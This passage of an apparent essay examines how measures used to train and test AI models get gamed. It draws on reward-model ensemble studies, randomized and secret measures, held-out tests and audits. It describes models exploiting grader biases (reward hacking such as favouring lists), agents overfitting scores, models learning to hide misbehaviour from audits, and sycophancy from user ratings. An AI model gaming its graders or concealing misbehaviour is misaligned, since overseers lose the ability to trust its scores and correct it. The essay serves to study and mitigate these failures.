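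Errors in AI tests can easily be correlated. If a developer uses five tests, the same automatic grader may mark all of them, or they may all consist of short, polite questions unlike the situations in which a model would misbehave. A developer who wants protection should therefore consider how a new test could fail, and prefer one that fails differently from the others. For example, a test that measures honesty by what a model does with a company's accounts might add more protection than four more questionnaires would.

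This calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the candidates don't cause them. Either assumption may fail once training has rewarded models for exploiting a test's weaknesses.

### Training against several reward models

Training can turn a rare error into regular behaviour, so a group of reward models protects against it only when at least some of them give the error a lower score. The way a developer combines their scores also matters. Suppose five reward models each give an honest answer 6 points. An answer that uses a trick gets 12 from one model and 5 from each of the other four. Training on the average score will favour the trick, by 6.4 to 6, while training on the lowest score will favour the honest answer, by 6 to 5. But if all five models score the trick above 6, both rules will favour it.

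In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested cautious rules of this kind in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained groups of reward models that differed only in their random starting points, then scored each answer by either the group's lowest score or its average minus a deduction for disagreement. A larger reward model stood in for human judges, so the researchers could see when answers' scores rose but their quality, as measured by the larger model, fell.

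Using these rules to pick the best of many answers almost eliminated the fall in true quality. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour prevented it. These results are encouraging, but the larger model's preferences were correct by definition, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes that a real group of reward models might learn from the people who supplied their comparisons.

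Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared mistakes the same year, in *Helping or Herding?* Their reward models gave similar scores to ordinary answers but different scores to the unfamiliar answers that training produced, so combining them reduced reward hacking. It helped more when the reward models had gone through separate initial training on text than when they differed only in the later stage. Some reward hacking remained because all the reward models made the same error. For instance, models trained to be helpful increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and combining the reward models didn't prevent this because they all favored lists in their scores.

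Both experiments used models that are small by today's standards, so the benefit may be larger or smaller now. The failures occurred because reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share whatever faults those comparisons contain, and this does not depend on model size.

Developers also combine reward models that measure different qualities. In another 2023 paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues found that each model's score was a useful guide only up to a certain point, which depended on how the scores were correlated. Their method kept training from pushing a score past that point. To find it, though, they needed another measure of quality, which developers often lack.

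Manheim gives similar advice about people, suggesting that a controller can reward them for reaching a standard instead of maximising a number. He also gives an example of how this can go wrong. When regulators limited the hours that airline crews could work, airlines that had to log those hours tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, which may have left some crews more tired than before. A model with a capped reward has no comparable reason to move up to a limit unless another part of the reward gives it one, but it also has no reason to do better than the cap.

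Rubrics, which are checklists of separate criteria for a good answer, are a more recent way to train on many measures. Even with twenty criteria, if one automatic judge marks them all, its bias can affect every mark, as in the 2026 experiments with biased judges.

### Keeping people unsure what will count

A controller can also make measures harder to exploit by not revealing which ones she will use. Smith suggested this as a remedy for gaming, along with using a range of indicators. A hospital has less to gain from holding down one figure if it does not know which figure will determine next year's target.

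In the three-task example, suppose the controller finds a way to assess independent thinking too, but can assess only one task a year. She announces that she will draw the task at random and pay a bonus of 0.75 for each unit of effort on it. The teacher then expects an average bonus of 0.25 per unit of effort on every task. If the teacher does not mind risk, she will put 0.625 units of effort into each, as if the controller had measured all three and paid 0.25 for each unit. With all three tasks equally important, the value of her teaching is 0.244, well above any value in the earlier table. A random draw reduces the amount of measurement needed, but it cannot protect work that nobody knows how to assess.

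Manheim considers three related methods a controller can use: keeping a measure secret, choosing it after the work is finished, or announcing the measures but drawing their weights at random. All three make manipulation less rewarding, but they can seem unfair to the people whose pay or jobs depend on the result. Choosing the measure afterwards also lets the controller favour her friends. One compromise is to publish the full list of measures and the procedure in advance, leaving only the weights open, and perhaps to let an outsider make the choice.

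Keeping a measure secret also becomes less effective over time, because people can infer the measure from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when the controller uses them once and then changes them, as examiners do by writing new questions each year.

These methods don't transfer equally well to AI. Like a school, a research team or company that does not know next year's test questions has a reason to improve its models more generally. But a model in training does not usually plan around uncertainty. In the simplest training methods, drawing one of five graders at random for each answer pushes the model in the same direction, on average, as using the mean of their five scores. The random draw adds noise and may save money, but training will still reward a trick that raises the mean.

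Measures can also stop offering protection when controllers put them to new uses. Manheim describes a reading check for six-year-olds in England that began as a way to identify children who needed help and later became a way to judge their teachers. *Performance measurement in the public sector* (2002) recommends limiting in advance what measurement is for and where people use the results, and advises against giving any one party a monopoly on interpreting the figures. An AI developer makes the same kind of change when it adopts a diagnostic test as a release requirement or a training reward, and it should expect the test to become less useful for diagnosis.

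### Held-out measures and audits

A held-out measure can reveal that an apparent improvement is false, provided it does not share the errors of the other measures. Unlike an extra reward, it does not train the model to improve.

In the selection example, the winner on five tests with correlated errors has an expected score of 3.17 but an expected true quality of 1.98. On a held-out test with independent errors, it would score about 1.98 on average, and the developer would see from the drop that the first score was inflated. If the held-out test's errors were as correlated with those of the other five tests as those are with one another, the winner would score about 2.97 on average. The developer would see only a slight drop and wrongly conclude that the result had held up.

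New questions of the same kind can therefore catch a model that has memorised old answers, but not one that exploits a bias in the grader. A better check would measure the result in another way, as Liang and colleagues did when they asked whether chatbot customers had ended up with a suitable television.

Repeated use weakens even a good held-out measure. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer retrains it after each failure without fixing the fault, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

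Automated research makes this harder to avoid, because an AI agent assigned to raise a score can try far more variants than a person could. With one test and the same errors as before, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of 1.77 with 100 candidates and 2.72 with 10,000. Developers can let the agent see the score it is working on, but should hide the held-out results from it until it has finished.

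Audits check the record itself. Goddard and colleagues point out that more auditing costs money, and that it may be hard to know whom to penalise. For example, doctors and nurses may record everything truthfully, but someone more senior may then manipulate the figures.

An AI developer can often audit more easily, since a log may contain every command a model ran. How the developer uses the findings matters as much as how many it makes. The audit remains a check on training if the developer uses them to close a loophole or discard a faulty task. But if it penalises the model for what the audit finds, the audit becomes another measure the model is trained to satisfy, and the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour. Staff can also learn from an audit how to hide things better, but they may leave, whereas the developer may build its next model from the parameters of one that has learned to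 hide misbehaviour.

### Which remedies need people?

Some of Smith's strategies have no real equivalent for a model. For example, a developer cannot make a model less short-sighted by offering it a long-term career. The developer can change which consequences count towards the reward, or have an overseer look ahead as in MONA, but neither gives the model a stake in its own long-term future.

Involving staff does not transfer well to AI training either, although it was one of the two most widely helpful techniques in the 2001 table. In a hospital, it helps partly because staff who accept a measure as fair are less inclined to cheat. A model's agreement that a test is fair offers no such assurance, because training will still reinforce a trick that scores well. A developer can, however, ask a model how it might exploit a proposed test, as Manheim recommends asking people before a measure comes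 into use, and the answers may be useful.

Benchmarks that do not depend on past results are easy to set for a model, but ordinary training seldom needs them, because a reward does not normally become harder to earn after the model does well. Such benchmarks would be as useful for a research team with quarterly targets as they are for a hospital.

The AI equivalent of client satisfaction is users' ratings. Goddard and Smith expected measuring client satisfaction to worsen as many dysfunctional responses as it reduced, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that their caution also applies to AI. Ratings can show that an assistant is rude or confusing, which a test of factual accuracy would miss, but they are a poor guide to whether it has told users something they did not want to hear.
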